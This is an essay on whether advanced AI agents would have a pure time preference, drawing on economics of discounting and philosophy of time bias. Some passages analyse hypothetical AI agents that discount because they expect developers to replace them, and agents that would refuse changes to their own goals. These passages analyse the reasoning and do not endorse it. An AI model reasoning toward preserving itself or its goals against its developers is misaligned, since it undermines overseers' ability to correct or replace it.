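# Whether Advanced AI Agents Would Have Any Pure Time Preference

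## Pure time preference and the other reasons to want things sooner

Pure time preference is valuing an outcome less only because it comes later. Someone has it if they would rather have a pleasant hour today than an equally pleasant hour a year from now, when both are certain. Economists and philosophers have argued about it since the nineteenth century, mostly because it bears on how much people should save and how much one generation should give up for the next. Another question is whether advanced AI agents, meaning systems that pursue goals by choosing actions over many steps with little supervision, would care less about an outcome merely because it is fifty years away.

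An agent's patience determines whether distant benefits can influence what it does now. If a developer promises an AI system a benefit decades from now in return for cooperation today, the promise can motivate the system only if it gives some weight to benefits that far away. The same is true of any plan of the system's own that requires a sacrifice now for a later benefit.

Much of what looks like impatience has little to do with time itself. People want things sooner because they may die first, because they expect to be richer later, because money in hand earns interest, or because they have trouble imagining the future. In *Time Discounting and Time Preference*, a survey of the economics and psychology of such choices, Frederick, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue (2002) use "time discounting" for any reason to care less about a later consequence, and "time preference" only for preferring utility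 now to utility later. An AI agent's effective discount rate, the rate at which it acts as if it discounts, likewise reflects all its reasons for discounting. Pure time preference is one part of that rate and could be zero.

### The discounted sum and its half-life

The standard formula goes back to a five-page article that the economist Paul Samuelson published in 1937. Divide time into periods, and let u₀, u₁, u₂ and so on stand for the utility of each period, a number for how good that period's outcome is by the agent's own standard. The value of the whole stream today is

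V = u₀ + γu₁ + γ²u₂ + γ³u₃ + …

The discount factor γ (gamma) is the weight on utility one period later relative to the same utility now. With γ = 0.95 and yearly periods, next year's utility counts for 95% of this year's and the year after's for about 90%. With γ = 1 there is no discounting. Where time runs continuously, the sum becomes an integral:

V = ∫ e^(−ρt) u(t) dt, from t = 0 to t = T

Here ρ (rho) is the rate of pure time preference and T is the last moment that counts. An agent with ρ = 0 is fully patient. The two versions agree when γ = e^(−ρ). Economists, including Frederick and colleagues, often write γ = 1/(1 + ρ) instead. The difference is small at low rates. At 5% a year, γ is 0.951 by the first formula and 0.952 by the second.

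A yearly rate ρ is easier to picture as a half-life, the delay at which an outcome loses half its weight. This happens when e^(−ρt) = ½, so the half-life is ln 2 divided by ρ, or about 0.693/ρ.

| Rate of pure time preference | Half-life | Weight after 10 years | Weight after 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 1 | 1 |
| 0.1% a year | about 693 years | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| 1% a year | about 69 years | 0.90 | 0.37 |
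| 10% a year | about 7 years | 0.37 | 0.00005 |

Over ten years, an agent with a rate of 0.1% and one with a rate of 1% behave much alike. Over a century, the first still gives an outcome nine tenths of its weight, while the second gives it little more than a third. For a benefit due in fifty years, the weights at the three positive rates in the table are 0.95, 0.61 and 0.007. We therefore need to know how much an AI agent discounts, even if the rate is small. An agent with a yearly rate of 1% would seem patient in almost any test that a laboratory could complete, but it would give an event five centuries away less than a hundredth of the weight it would give the same event now.

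The weights in the formula apply to utility, not to money or any other resource that the agent turns into something it cares about. The economist Irving Fisher illustrated this distinction by plotting this year's consumption against next year's and looking at how much of one a person would trade for the other. When consumption differs between the two years, the trade reflects both time preference and the fact that an extra unit means less to someone who already has more. It reflects pure time preference alone only along the diagonal, where consumption is the same in both years.

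Samuelson himself thought it "completely arbitrary" to assume that people maximise a sum of this kind. Economists adopted the formula anyway, and came to represent every motive for wanting things sooner with a single number.

### Hazard, growth, opportunity cost and foresight

Hazard is the risk that the reward, or the agent, will be gone before the reward is due. The Scottish economist John Rae had the idea in 1834, when he noticed that sailors and soldiers spent freely, while people in healthy places and safe trades saved. *On hyperbolic discounting and uncertain hazard rates* (Sozou 1998) shows that if the risk of losing a reward is known and constant, an agent that simply maximises its expected reward should discount exponentially, at a constant rate per unit of time. With a constant hazard rate h, the chance that the reward survives to time t is e^(−ht). If the agent also has a rate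 of pure time preference ρ, it weights the reward by a further e^(−ρt), which gives a combined discount factor of e^(−(ρ+h)t). The overall discount rate is therefore the sum of the two, and one cannot tell from that rate alone how much comes from each.

The risk that a promise will be broken is another reason to prefer a payoff sooner. Cavatorta and Groom (2019) treat doubt about whether a promised payoff will ever come as a discounting effect in addition to pure time preference. An agent with ρ = 0 that puts the chance of default at 5% a year would give a promise due in fifty years a weight of about 0.08. Someone who wants their distant promise to carry weight therefore has to consider both the agent's patience and the promise's credibility, but controls only the credibility.

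A preference for certainty can look like impatience in experiments with human subjects. In a study by Gideon Keren and Peter Roelofsma, reported by Frederick and colleagues, 82% of one group chose 100 Dutch florins immediately over 110 in a month. Another group chose between a 50% chance of 100 florins immediately and a 50% chance of 110 in a month, and only 39% took the immediate option. Under the standard theory, halving both probabilities should not affect the choice, because it scales both options equally. Much of the appeal of the immediate 100 florins seems to have been that it was certain.

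Growth gives a different reason, which applies even when nothing is at risk. If an agent expects to have more later, an extra unit later does less for it. Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge mathematician who himself thought it wrong to discount later enjoyments for their lateness, worked out in 1928 how this combines with time preference. In the notation now usual, the Keynes–Ramsey rule is

r = ρ + ηg

Here g is the yearly growth rate of consumption, and η (eta), which measures how fast returns diminish, is the percentage by which the value of one more unit falls when consumption rises by 1%. The discount rate on consumption, r, is the yearly return at which giving up consumption to invest breaks even. Suppose someone gives up one unit today and gets back e^(rt) units at time t. The value of each of those units is multiplied by e^(−ρt) because of pure time preference, and by e^(−ηgt) because the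 recipient is richer by then. The exchange breaks even when the return exactly offsets both factors, which gives the rule r = ρ + ηg.

Hilary Greaves's *Discounting for climate change*, an early version of her survey *Discounting for Public Policy* (2017), compares several well-known choices of discount rate. A French government report of 2005 used a pure time preference of zero but still arrived at a discount rate of 4% a year, because it assumed 2% growth and η = 2. The economist Nicholas Stern used a pure time preference of 0.1%, growth of 1.3% and η = 1, which gives 1.4%. William Nordhaus used 1%, 2% and 2, which gives 5%. At these rates, Stern gives an extra unit of consumption in a hundred years a weight of about 0.25, and Nordhaus gives it less than 0.01. Only 0.9 of the 3.6 percentage points between their rates comes from pure time preference. The rest comes from different assumptions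 about growth and about how fast extra consumption loses its value.

An AI agent's η depends on what it wants, so human estimates of η do not apply to it. If the millionth unit of some resource is worth as much to the agent as the first, then η = 0 and expected growth gives it no reason to want resources sooner. If a modest amount nearly satisfies its goal, η is high, and an agent that expects to be rich later will want resources sooner even with ρ = 0.

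Opportunity cost concerns what the agent could do with a thing in the meantime. Frederick and colleagues give the case of a person who prefers $100 now to $200 in ten years. At an interest rate of a little over 7%, $100 doubles in ten years, so even a perfectly patient person who can earn more than that should take the money now and spend more than $200 later. If people could lend and borrow freely at one rate, their choices between sums of money at different dates would depend on that rate and not on their patience. The same would be true of an AI agent choosing between computing power today and more of it next year. If it can put resources to productive use, they are worth more to it early than late, however patient it is.

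The fourth reason is poor foresight. The economist Arthur Pigou wrote in 1920 that "our telescopic faculty is defective", so that people see future pleasures on a diminished scale. Xavier Gabaix and David Laibson turned a version of this idea into a model in *Myopia and Discounting* (2017). Their agents have no time preference at all. To judge a future event, an agent simulates it in its head, and the simulation is unbiased but noisy, with noise that grows in proportion to the delay. A sensible agent does not take a noisy estimate at face value. It shades the estimate towards what it would have expected anyway, and the noisier the estimate, the more it shades. If that prior expectation is zero, the result is a weight of

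D(t) = 1 / (1 + αt)

on an event at delay t, where α is the noise that each year of delay adds, relative to how much such events vary in the first place (both measured as variances). With α = 0.1 an event ten years off gets half weight, and with α = 0.01 it gets 0.91. Better forecasters have a smaller α, so they discount less.

Of the four components, this one is the most likely to shrink as AI systems improve, and it would do so even if their values stayed the same. The agent adjusts noisy estimates towards its prior expectation, which looks like discounting only when that expectation is close to zero. An agent that expects the far future to hold large stakes by default would adjust a small, noisy estimate upwards.

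### When to wait, and what an agent's choices reveal

*Why wait?* (Tannira and Bettencourt, 2026) finds the same structure in timing decisions across economics, evolutionary biology, psychology and machine learning. A reward usually grows if the agent waits, while a discount function shrinks, and the value of collecting at a given moment is the product of the two. Because the growth rates of the two factors add, that value rises as long as the reward's growth rate exceeds the discount rate, which is the percentage rate at which the discount function falls. The agent should therefore wait until the two rates are equal, then collect.

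Suppose a reward starts at zero and grows by the same absolute amount every year. After τ years its percentage growth rate is 1/τ, which is 20% a year after five years and 5% after twenty. An agent with a discount rate of 5% should therefore collect at year 20, and an agent with a rate of 1% at year 100. An agent with a rate of zero should always keep waiting, which is one example of the problems that arise when an agent without time preference has an endless future.

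Tannira and Bettencourt trace discounting to three broad origins: intrinsic impatience, the hazard of not being able to collect the reward, and a change in the standard against which the agent measures the reward, as when prices rise. They regard hazard as the most important. Their rule makes it hard to infer an agent's patience from its behaviour, because only the gap between its discount rate and the reward's expected growth rate affects the decision. An agent that discounts at 5% and expects 7% growth will make the same choice as one that discounts at 2% and expects 4%.

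Suppose an AI agent has no pure time preference (ρ = 0) but believes that each year there is a 5% chance its developers will replace it with a successor that does not share its goals, in which case any payoff still outstanding is lost. The chance that it is still there after t years is 0.95^t, which is the weight that a constant, continuously compounded discount rate of 5.1% would give. If the agent can have 100 units of something it values now or 150 in ten years, the later offer is worth 150 × 0.60, or about 90, so it takes the 100. If the later offer is 170, it is worth about 102, so the agent waits. A second agent that is certain of surviving but has a pure time preference of 5.1% would make the same choices in both cases, and for every other pair of amounts and dates.

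Changing the hazard distinguishes the two agents. If both believe a guarantee that they will run undisturbed for the next ten years, the agent that feared replacement will now wait for the 150, while the impatient one will still take the 100. One could also offer payoffs that replacement does not threaten, such as a lasting change in the world that the agent wants whether or not it is around. Tannira and Bettencourt ask for experiments of this general kind, in which the researcher varies the growth of rewards separately from the hazards. Either method depends on knowing what the agent believes, and a guarantee it does not trust would not change its behaviour.

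Research on people shows how hard it is to isolate pure time preference. Frederick and colleagues collected published estimates of human discount rates and found implied annual rates from −6% to infinity, with no sign that the range had narrowed over the decades. Many of the studies mixed several motives together. In one, Uri Benzion and two colleagues asked respondents to imagine arriving to collect money they had earned, only to learn that the institute was "financially solid" but "temporarily short of funds", and then to name the later sum that would make up for the wait. The respondents had also lived through triple-digit inflation, so their answers are very unlikely to reflect time preference alone.

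### What "the AI's discount rate" can refer to

People who talk about an AI system's discount rate may mean any of three quantities, and an estimate of one can't be used for the others.

In reinforcement learning, a system learns from numerical rewards, and engineers usually set a discount factor γ in the training algorithm that fixes how much a reward some steps ahead counts towards the training signal. Tannira and Bettencourt describe this factor as mostly a matter of computational convenience. They also note that it is commonly read as the probability that the interaction continues for another step, which makes 1 − γ the probability that it ends. On either reading, γ applies per step, so it implies a yearly discount rate only once the length of a step is specified. A γ of 0.99 halves the weight of a reward about every 69 steps, which is about a minute if a step lasts a second and more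 than two months if it lasts a day.

Researchers can estimate a trained system's effective discount rate by offering it choices between smaller, sooner rewards and larger, later ones, then fitting a curve to its answers. This rate combines any pure time preference with the effects of hazard, growth, opportunity cost and forecasting error.

Whether a system has a pure time preference depends on how it weights outcomes at different times in its final goals, the things it wants for their own sake rather than as a means to something else. For example, a system whose final goal is the disappearance of some disease has a pure time preference if it values that disappearance less in 2090 than in 2040, setting aside the people who would suffer in between.

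Training influences what final goals a system ends up with, if any, and those goals together with its beliefs produce its choices. Engineers could train a system with a discount factor γ below 1 and get one whose final goals don't weight outcomes by date. A system with such goals could still choose impatiently because it expects to be switched off. So inferring a system's time preference from its training setup, or from its answers to a questionnaire, requires a further argument about how the training shaped the preference or how the preference shaped the answers.

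### Discount rates and deadlines

The integral given earlier can represent a limited concern with the future in two ways, through the rate ρ or through the end date T. These are easy to confuse because an agent with a high ρ and an agent with an early T both ignore the next century, but they lead to different choices in almost every other case.

An agent that discounts at 10% a year and has no end date differs from one that does not discount at all but cares only about the next thirty days. Within the month, the second agent is perfectly patient and will give up a unit today for slightly more than a unit on day 30. No payoff after that date can affect its decisions, however large. The first agent gives an event a hundred years away a weight of about 0.00005, so a large enough prize could in principle still change its decision. Under Tannira and Bettencourt's rule, if a reward grows by 3%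 a year without end, the first agent collects it at once, while the second waits until the last moment of day 30 to collect it.

Deadlines matter for AI systems because training is often divided into episodes, separate stretches of activity over which the algorithm adds up the reward. A system that came to care only about reward within the episode would be myopic, meaning indifferent to consequences beyond some near point, even if its rate of pure time preference, ρ, were zero. It would give no weight to a promise due in fifty years, though someone who knew only that the system did not discount might expect the promise to count in full.

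## The argument that discounting for time alone is irrational

Very capable agents make fewer mistakes, so if weighting outcomes by their dates is a mistake, we have some reason to expect that such an agent's final goals would not include such weighting. Many philosophers think it is a mistake. They believe in time neutrality, the view that the timing of a benefit is in itself no reason to care more or less about it, and they conclude that a person with a pure time preference is irrational, immoral or both. Whether a capable agent would avoid the mistake depends on what kind of mistake it is.

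### Caring equally about every part of one's life

*Rationality and Time Bias* (Podgorski, 2025) traces the criticism of impatience back at least to Plato, whose Socrates compares the pull of near pleasures to the way near objects look larger than distant ones. Henry Sidgwick, a Victorian moral philosopher, turned the criticism into a principle, denying that "the mere difference of priority and posteriority in time" is a reasonable ground for caring more about what one feels at one moment than at another. On this principle, nobody should choose a smaller pleasure now over a greater one later, except to allow for the risk that the later one will never come.

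*A Mathematical Theory of Saving* (Ramsey, 1928) works out how much of its income a nation should save, assuming that it does not discount later enjoyments. Ramsey made the moral judgement that such discounting is "ethically indefensible", and added that it "arises merely from the weakness of the imagination". This second remark is a guess about psychology, and it implies that someone who pictured the future as vividly as the present would not discount it at all. If that were also true of AI systems, one that forecast well would have no pure time preference, whether or not it accepted Ramsey's moral judgement.

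But a person could see the future clearly and still care less about it. Parfit, in *Rationality and Time* (1984), imagines such a person, Proximus, who knows the facts, thinks clearly and has no wish to be different. He cares more about what will happen to him soon, an attitude Parfit calls the bias towards the near. Given a choice between a mild pain soon and a much worse one later, he often chooses the worse one.

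Parfit thinks that by far the best objection to Proximus, who cares more about pains that will come sooner, is that a pain doesn't hurt any less when it comes just because it was once far in the future. Proximus can agree, because he considers both how bad a pain will be and how soon it will come. The objector still has to show that the timing shouldn't count.

The objection also creates a problem for people who care mainly about their own lives. A pain is no less painful because someone else feels it, yet they give other people's pains less weight. Parfit uses this point against the theory that each of us has most reason to do whatever is best for ourselves. Its defenders hold that it matters a great deal whose pain it is but not when it occurs, and they need a further argument for treating the two questions differently. Sidgwick had already noticed that if an egoist may ask why he should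 give up his own happiness for the greater happiness of another person, someone like Proximus may ask why he should give up a present pleasure for a greater one in the future. An agent that gives equal weight to pains whoever feels them and whenever they occur does not face this problem.

Parfit then asks how we feel about the past. Suppose you wake up in hospital and a drug has removed your memory of the previous day. Either you had ten hours of surgery without anaesthetic yesterday, or you will have one hour of it later today. Most people would hope they had the ten hours yesterday. If a pain's position relative to the present can't matter, this hope is irrational, and most people find that hard to believe.

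One could reply that it makes sense to care less about the past because we cannot change it. But a prisoner who knows he will be tortured this afternoon, and can do nothing about it, does not feel as though the torture were already over. One could also reply that time really passes, so past pain no longer matters at all. That would make it irrational to be distressed on learning that your mother suffered for months before she died, which is just as hard to believe.

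Parfit concluded that caring less about the further future may be irrational, but that we can't be sure until we know why it would be.

### Discounting what happens to other people

Parfit was more certain that governments should not discount for time alone. In *An Attack on the Social Discount Rate*, he calls it "indefensible" to reduce the moral weight of a policy's effects by a fixed percentage for each year of delay. At 5% a year, an effect next year counts more than a thousand times as much as the same effect in 200 years.

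He considers six arguments for discounting of this kind, and answers most of them by pointing out that they support discounting for something other than time. Predictions about the distant future are often less reliable, but that is a reason to discount for unreliability, and some predictions, such as that a particular building will have fallen down, become more reliable the further ahead the date is. The argument from growth fails for any successors who are poorer than we are, and the argument from opportunity cost fails for benefits that nobody can invest. If a new airport destroys beautiful countryside, people could not have invested the enjoyment they lose next year, so opportunity cost gives no reason to count it for more than the enjoyment that others lose decades later.

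Another argument for discounting is that without it, a small benefit that lasts indefinitely could justify any sacrifice today. Parfit replies that people who say this really believe that no generation has to give up more than a certain amount, and that they should say so. Suppose we could prevent either a minor catastrophe soon or a major one much later, with the same sacrifice. A limit on sacrifice gives no reason to prevent the minor one instead, but a discount rate could lead us to do so. In response to the argument that a democratic government should discount because its voters do, Parfit separates whether a government should follow its voters from whether the voters are right.

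The remaining argument is that we may care more about people close to us, such as our children. Parfit grants that effects on our children should perhaps concern us more than effects on our grandchildren, but he doubts that effects on the fifth generation should concern us more than effects on the sixth. He also thinks that special relationships make no difference when our actions may inflict severe harm.

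Mogensen's *'The only ethical argument for positive 𝛿'?* defends this argument at length (𝛿 is another symbol for ρ). Mogensen cares more about his wife than about anyone else, but does not think that other people have a lower moral status. He argues that we could likewise care less about distant generations without thinking that they matter less. Such reasons are agent-relative, meaning that a particular person has them because of their relationship to someone else. Mogensen also rejects Parfit's claim about severe harm, since most of us would think it worse to divert a runaway trolley onto our own child than onto a stranger, even to save five other people.

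Mogensen's argument supports only a rate that falls over time. Concern for our family adds to the concern we owe everyone, so our distant descendants should never count for less than strangers living today. At a constant rate of 1.5% a year, one person's welfare today would count as much as the welfare of 1,710 descendants 500 years from now. To keep those descendants from counting for less than living strangers, we would have to value one of ourselves at least as much as 1,710 strangers. Mogensen finds this excessive and suggests that the weight on future people should probably never fall below 1/500.

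No individual has special ties to everyone's descendants, but Mogensen thinks that everyone alive today might have such ties collectively. In a comparable case, two parents acting together can save exactly two of three drowning children. Each parent has one child among the three, and the third is a stranger to both. It seems that they should save their own two, although neither parent has any reason to prefer the other's child to the stranger. People alive today might likewise have a joint reason to put the next generation first.

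This is still not a defence of pure time preference, as Mogensen acknowledges, because the weight depends on how closely people are related and only indirectly on when they live. An AI system could conceivably have special ties too, for example to its users or developers. If those ties weakened over time, it would give less weight to later people, but never less than it gave to strangers.

### The argument from arbitrariness

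Behind the criticism of both Proximus and governments is the claim that lateness is an arbitrary thing to care about. Podgorski states the argument against Proximus's bias in roughly these steps:

1. A rational agent's preferences, at any given time, do not respond to arbitrary differences.
2. Whether an experience will come soon or in the distant future is an arbitrary difference.
3. The preferences of an agent biased towards the near do respond to this difference.
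4. Therefore, the bias towards the near is irrational.

A difference is arbitrary in this sense if it gives no reason to prefer one thing to another. The argument does not imply that ordinary tastes are irrational, because someone who prefers chocolate ice cream to vanilla usually enjoys it more, and enjoyment is a reason. Since the third premise only describes the bias, critics have to reject one of the first two.

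The best support for the argument comes from strange cases. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Parfit describes a man who cares about his future pains except those that will fall on a Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday to avoid a mild pain on Wednesday. Podgorski's example is Garfield, who would rather have an operation without anaesthetic next Tuesday than with it next Monday, because he especially dreads pain on Mondays. Almost everyone thinks something is wrong with both men. If the problem is that they let a mere date determine how much a pain matters, Proximus has the same problem.

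The most radical reply comes from David Hume, the eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher. He thought a desire could be contrary to reason only if it rested on a false belief or led someone to choose means that would not achieve their end. Otherwise, he wrote, it is not contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the whole world to a scratch on one's finger. People who agree with Hume reject the first premise. They can still criticise preferences that conflict with each other, such as preferring apples to oranges, oranges to bananas and bananas to apples, but they cannot criticise a single preference for lacking a good reason. The philosophers Rosemary Lowry and Martin Peterson hold the milder view that some grounds for preference are neither good nor bad, and that it is permissible to prefer things on those grounds.

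Other replies challenge the second premise. If wanting something gives you a reason to pursue it, then Garfield's hatred of Monday pain gives him a reason to avoid it, and a person who wants good things sooner has a reason to choose the sooner one. Saad argues that everyone has a reason to prefer good things sooner. On one theory of time, past events remain part of reality while future events do not exist yet, so an event that happens earlier will have existed for longer. If existing for longer makes a good event better, then good things are better when they happen earlier. Podgorski answers that a longer-lasting pleasure contains more pleasure, but a pleasure that ended long ago does not keep growing.

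Podgorski concludes that the arbitrariness argument works only if rationality requires our desires to correspond to what is valuable, and what is valuable does not depend on our desires. Anyone who rejects this view will find it hard to say what is wrong with Garfield. That is a serious drawback if the question is how people ought to think, but a much smaller one if the question is whether an agent with Garfield's preferences could exist and be good at getting what it wants.

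### Whether anyone has a pure time preference

Greene, in *‘Pure’ Time Preferences Are Irrelevant to the Debate over Time Bias*, reports and replies to an objection from the philosopher Craig Callender. Callender says the argument condemns preferences based on time alone, which nobody has. As time passes we age, death comes closer and the world's entropy increases, so a delay always brings other considerations with it. To find a pure time preference, we would have to imagine a world so unlike ours that we could learn little from it about how to discount here.

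Greene replies that the argument applies even if lateness is only one of the reasons for a preference. Suppose you choose one cookie now over two tomorrow, partly because the experimenter may not keep her word and partly because now is sooner. The first reason is sensible, but the argument still applies to the second. Greene compares the second to choosing a fish and chip shop because it is more likely to give you food poisoning, which is a bad reason even if the shop is also cheaper.

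I find no fault in the logic of this reply, but it leaves open the empirical question of whether people ever base preferences on lateness itself. Greene accepts that researchers have not proved that they do. Callender's doubt has less force for artificial agents, because a programmer can write an objective that multiplies the value of outcomes by 0.95 for each year of delay, solely because they come later. An agent that pursued exactly this objective would have a pure time preference of about 5% a year.

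Greene thinks the debate depends on whether we can ever criticise the content of a preference. If we can, preferring a worse life because its pleasures come sooner is clearly open to criticism, and the right discount rate is zero. If we can't, people may discount however they like. Economists once took the first position. William Stanley Jevons wrote in 1871 that, apart from uncertainty, "time should have no influence" on how strongly future pleasures affect us. Later economists stopped judging what people want, and many settled on a compromise that accepts any discount rate as long as it is constant. Greene thinks arguments for neutrality don't support this compromise, just as an argument for abolishing tax doesn't support a flat tax. His one reservation concerns an agent that lives for ever, which might need a very slight preference for sooner pleasures to stop it from postponing its enjoyment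 endlessly.

### Ramsey's talk to the Apostles

On 28 February 1925, three years before he called discounting indefensible, Ramsey described discounting the future himself in a talk to the Apostles, a secret discussion society at Cambridge. He said that he pictured the world in perspective, with human beings in the foreground and the stars as small as threepenny bits, and that he applied the same perspective to time. The world would eventually cool and everything would die, but that was a long way off, and "its present value at compound interest is almost nothing".

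Dasgupta (2023), in *Notes to Ramsey and Intergenerational Welfare Economics* (*Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy*), says that we cannot tell whether Ramsey had changed his mind by 1928 or was merely presenting a more respectable view for a journal. Dasgupta prefers a third explanation, which he credits to the economist Ken-Ichi Akao, that Ramsey was giving his personal discount rate in the talk but discussing in the article the rate a society should use in deciding how much to save.

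This explanation makes the two statements consistent, but the personal rate is still open to criticism. Sidgwick's principle applies to individuals, and if discounting comes from a weak imagination, that is presumably true of personal discounting too. It is also odd to count the end of the world among Ramsey's private interests, since he would be long dead by then. He seems to have been describing how much he happened to care about the distant future of the world. Many of the goals people imagine an advanced AI system having are of this type. They concern how the world will be, whether or not the system is there to enjoy it, and the system holds them without having to justify them as public policy.

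### Whether the argument would change what an AI wants

Sidgwick and Parfit asked what an agent ought to care about. We can use their arguments to predict how an AI will behave only if capable agents come to recognise reasons of this kind and act on them. In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave a reason to doubt that they will. His orthogonality thesis holds that more or less any final goal can go with more or less any level of intelligence, where intelligence means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends.

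Bostrom discusses Parfit's man who doesn't mind pain on Tuesdays. This man may be insensitive to some reasons that a fully rational person would notice, but he could still be excellent at planning, and he would use that skill to move his pains to Tuesdays. An AI with a pure time preference of 5% could likewise calculate everything correctly, including that the later outcome would be just as good when it came, and still choose the sooner one.

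Some philosophers would disagree, because they think that anyone who fully understands that a consideration is arbitrary will be less moved by it, so a sufficiently intelligent Proximus would change. I think the burden is on them to explain how this would happen in a machine. A language model can already explain Sidgwick's principle well, but that ability is no evidence of how it weighs outcomes when it acts. But the orthogonality thesis concerns which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible, and gives little information about which are likely. It weakens the case for expecting a rate of exactly zero without making any positive rate more probable. To judge which rate is likely, we would have to know how the system got its goals.

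The argument could also influence an AI through the people who build it. In 2008, people interested in machine intelligence debated online whether a general AI should discount the future. Opponents of discounting pointed out that if each year's events count for 95% as much as the previous year's, it would be right to spare one person from torture today at the cost of the torture of 168 people a century later. It would also have been worth burning more than 1.2 billion people in 2008 to save the philosopher Giordano Bruno from the stake in 1600. Anyone who would refuse these trades, they argued, does not really have a pure time preference of 5%. They also objected to giving an AI a fixed planning horizon, because an AI whose concern ended after a thousand years would be willing to do something that destroyed the galaxy in year 1,001.

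Others in the debate were not convinced. They pointed out that we do very little for the dead, although we could still carry out many of their wishes, which suggests that our concern does fade with distance in time. Some cited interest rates as evidence that people value the present more, but under the Keynes–Ramsey rule a positive interest rate is compatible with a pure time preference of zero. A planning horizon may also be less dangerous than it sounds if the AI's task is to give people a world they are happy with. With a thousand-year horizon, for example, people alive in the final year would not be happy to learn that their galaxy was about to explode.

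One participant suggested that an AI with a 5% discount rate would have an enormous incentive to attempt time travel, because anything it achieved in the past would count for more. This follows only if the AI gives more weight to times further in the past. If it discounted the past as well as the future, it would have no such incentive. Someone else replied that an AI that did not discount at all would have an equally large incentive to gamble on escaping the death of the universe, so discounting is not the only source of extreme incentives.

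If an engineer thinks an AI should discount the future because it may not survive, and writes a fixed discount rate into its goals, the AI will keep discounting at that rate even if the danger later passes. An AI that has no discount rate in its goals and estimates the danger for itself will adjust. For a machine that does not age and can be restored from a backup, that estimate might be very low. A designer who accepts this should leave time preference out of an AI's final goals, whatever they think of Sidgwick's argument. But developers currently train their most capable systems and find out afterwards how they behave, rather than writing their final goals line by line, so a designer's good reasons for neutrality about time do not guarantee a neutral AI.

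### What the AI's goal is about

How well the argument fits an AI also depends on whose good, if anyone's, its goal concerns. Some systems might care about something like their own future, such as their continued operation or the reward they expect to receive. Sidgwick's principle would apply most directly to these systems, and so would Parfit's difficulty. Such a system would already favor its own future over anyone else's, and it could ask why it may not also favor its near future over its distant future.

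A system might instead care about the welfare of people in general because its developers trained it to. It would then have Ramsey's and Parfit's reasons for not discounting the good of others, and a death in 2090 should count for as much as a death in 2040. The philosophical argument seems to me most likely to predict behaviour correctly in this case, since time neutrality is part of the moral outlook that many people would want such a system to have. If the developers trained the system to serve its current users, however, its concern would be partial in something like Mogensen's sense, and it could reasonably put those users ahead of people not yet born.

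A third possibility is a goal that has nothing to do with anyone's welfare, such as proving as many theorems as possible. Discounting later theorems would not be unfair to anyone or make anyone's life worse. The only remaining objection is that the discounting is arbitrary, but so is wanting theorems. I do not see why an agent that was untroubled by having an arbitrary goal would give up the discounting.

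Greene objects that near-biased people prefer lives that are worse by their own standards. Proximus fits this description because his preference departs from his own standard for how bad a pain is. An AI that valued only a discounted total of theorems would have no second standard by which it was doing badly, and reflecting on its goals need not make it more patient. If it considered removing its discount rate, it would judge the change by its existing goals. The rewritten version would put off theorems that the current version wants soon, so the current version would have a reason to refuse.

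That holds as long as the agent's future selves agree with its present self about which trade-offs to make. If they disagree, the agent may have a reason to change its preferences that even Hume could accept.

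## What consistency over time requires of a discount rate

An agent's present and future selves can discount in the same way and still disagree about a trade, because they evaluate it from different dates. Ramsey noticed this in 1928 while extending his theory of saving to a nation that discounts. He assumed a constant rate because, he wrote, successive generations could not otherwise share the same system of preferences. His example was a rate at which enjoyment loses half its weight every hundred years, or about 0.7% a year.

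To show why, he imagined a rate that is higher for the first fifty years. Suppose it is 3% a year then and 1% afterwards. For someone in 1928, both 2000 and 2050 are more than fifty years away, so only the lower rate applies between them. That person would want the people of 2000 to give up one unit of enjoyment to provide two in 2050, because the two units count for 1.2 times as much as the one. The people of 2000, who discount in the same way from their own date, would refuse, because at 3% the two units count for only about 0.45 times as much as the one.

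Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, found the same conflict within a single life. He imagined a person with a fixed stock of consumption to spread over some period, who gives the utility of each moment a weight λ(t) that depends on its delay t from the present. The best plan today makes the weight, multiplied by the value of one more unit, the same at every date. Otherwise the person could gain by moving a unit from one date to another. When the person reconsiders later, every delay has shrunk, so the weights have changed. The old plan is still the best one only if all the weights have changed in the same proportion, and for that to hold at every later date they must have the form

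λ(t) = k^t

for some constant k, which is the discount factor. Strotz's argument leaves the value of k open. An agent with k = 1 does not discount at all, and an agent with k = 0.5 per day cares almost nothing about next month, but both will carry out their plans.

With any other weights, a person will abandon their plans even if everything turns out as they expected. Strotz thought someone who failed to notice this would become a spendthrift. Someone who did notice could restrict their future choices, as Ulysses did when he had his crew tie him to the mast, or choose the best plan that their later selves would follow.

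### A reversal and a money pump

Many people prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, but prefer $100 today to $110 tomorrow. Hyperbolic discounting produces this pattern. Suppose an agent values a payoff at its amount divided by (1 + delay in days) and must choose between 100 on day 30 and 120 on day 31. On day 0 the 100 is worth 100/31, or 3.23, and the 120 is worth 120/32, or 3.75, so the agent prefers the 120. On day 26 both are worth 20. On day 30 the 100 is worth 100 and the 120 is worth 60, so the agent prefers the 100.

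A trader can profit from this. Suppose the agent starts with a voucher for 100 on day 30. On day 0 the trader offers to exchange it for a voucher for 120 on day 31, for a fee of 0.5. The agent accepts, because the exchange is worth 0.52 to it. On day 30 the trader offers to reverse the exchange for another 0.5, and the agent accepts, because it would now pay up to 40 to do so. The agent ends up with its original voucher and has paid 1 in fees, and the trader can repeat this with new vouchers next month.

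An agent that foresaw the whole sequence would refuse the trade on day 0, but foresight is not always enough. *Rationality and Future Discounting* (Ahmed 2018) describes Alice, who always values a unit of well-being two days away at 0.2 units one day away, and a unit three days away at 0.8 units two days away. On Monday she expects 60 units on Wednesday and 60 on Thursday. She agrees to give up 20 of Wednesday's units for 30 more on Thursday, because on Monday those 30 are worth 24 of Wednesday's. On Tuesday she agrees to give up 40 of Thursday's units for 10 more on Wednesday, because the 40 are now worth only 8. She is left with 50 units on each day instead of 60.

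If Alice knew on Monday about Tuesday's offer, she would still accept both. If she refused Monday's offer, she would accept Tuesday's anyway and end up with 70 units on Wednesday and 20 on Thursday. By her Monday weights, that is worth 86 units on Wednesday, whereas 50 units on each day is worth 90. She could avoid a loss only by binding herself in advance to refuse Tuesday's offer.

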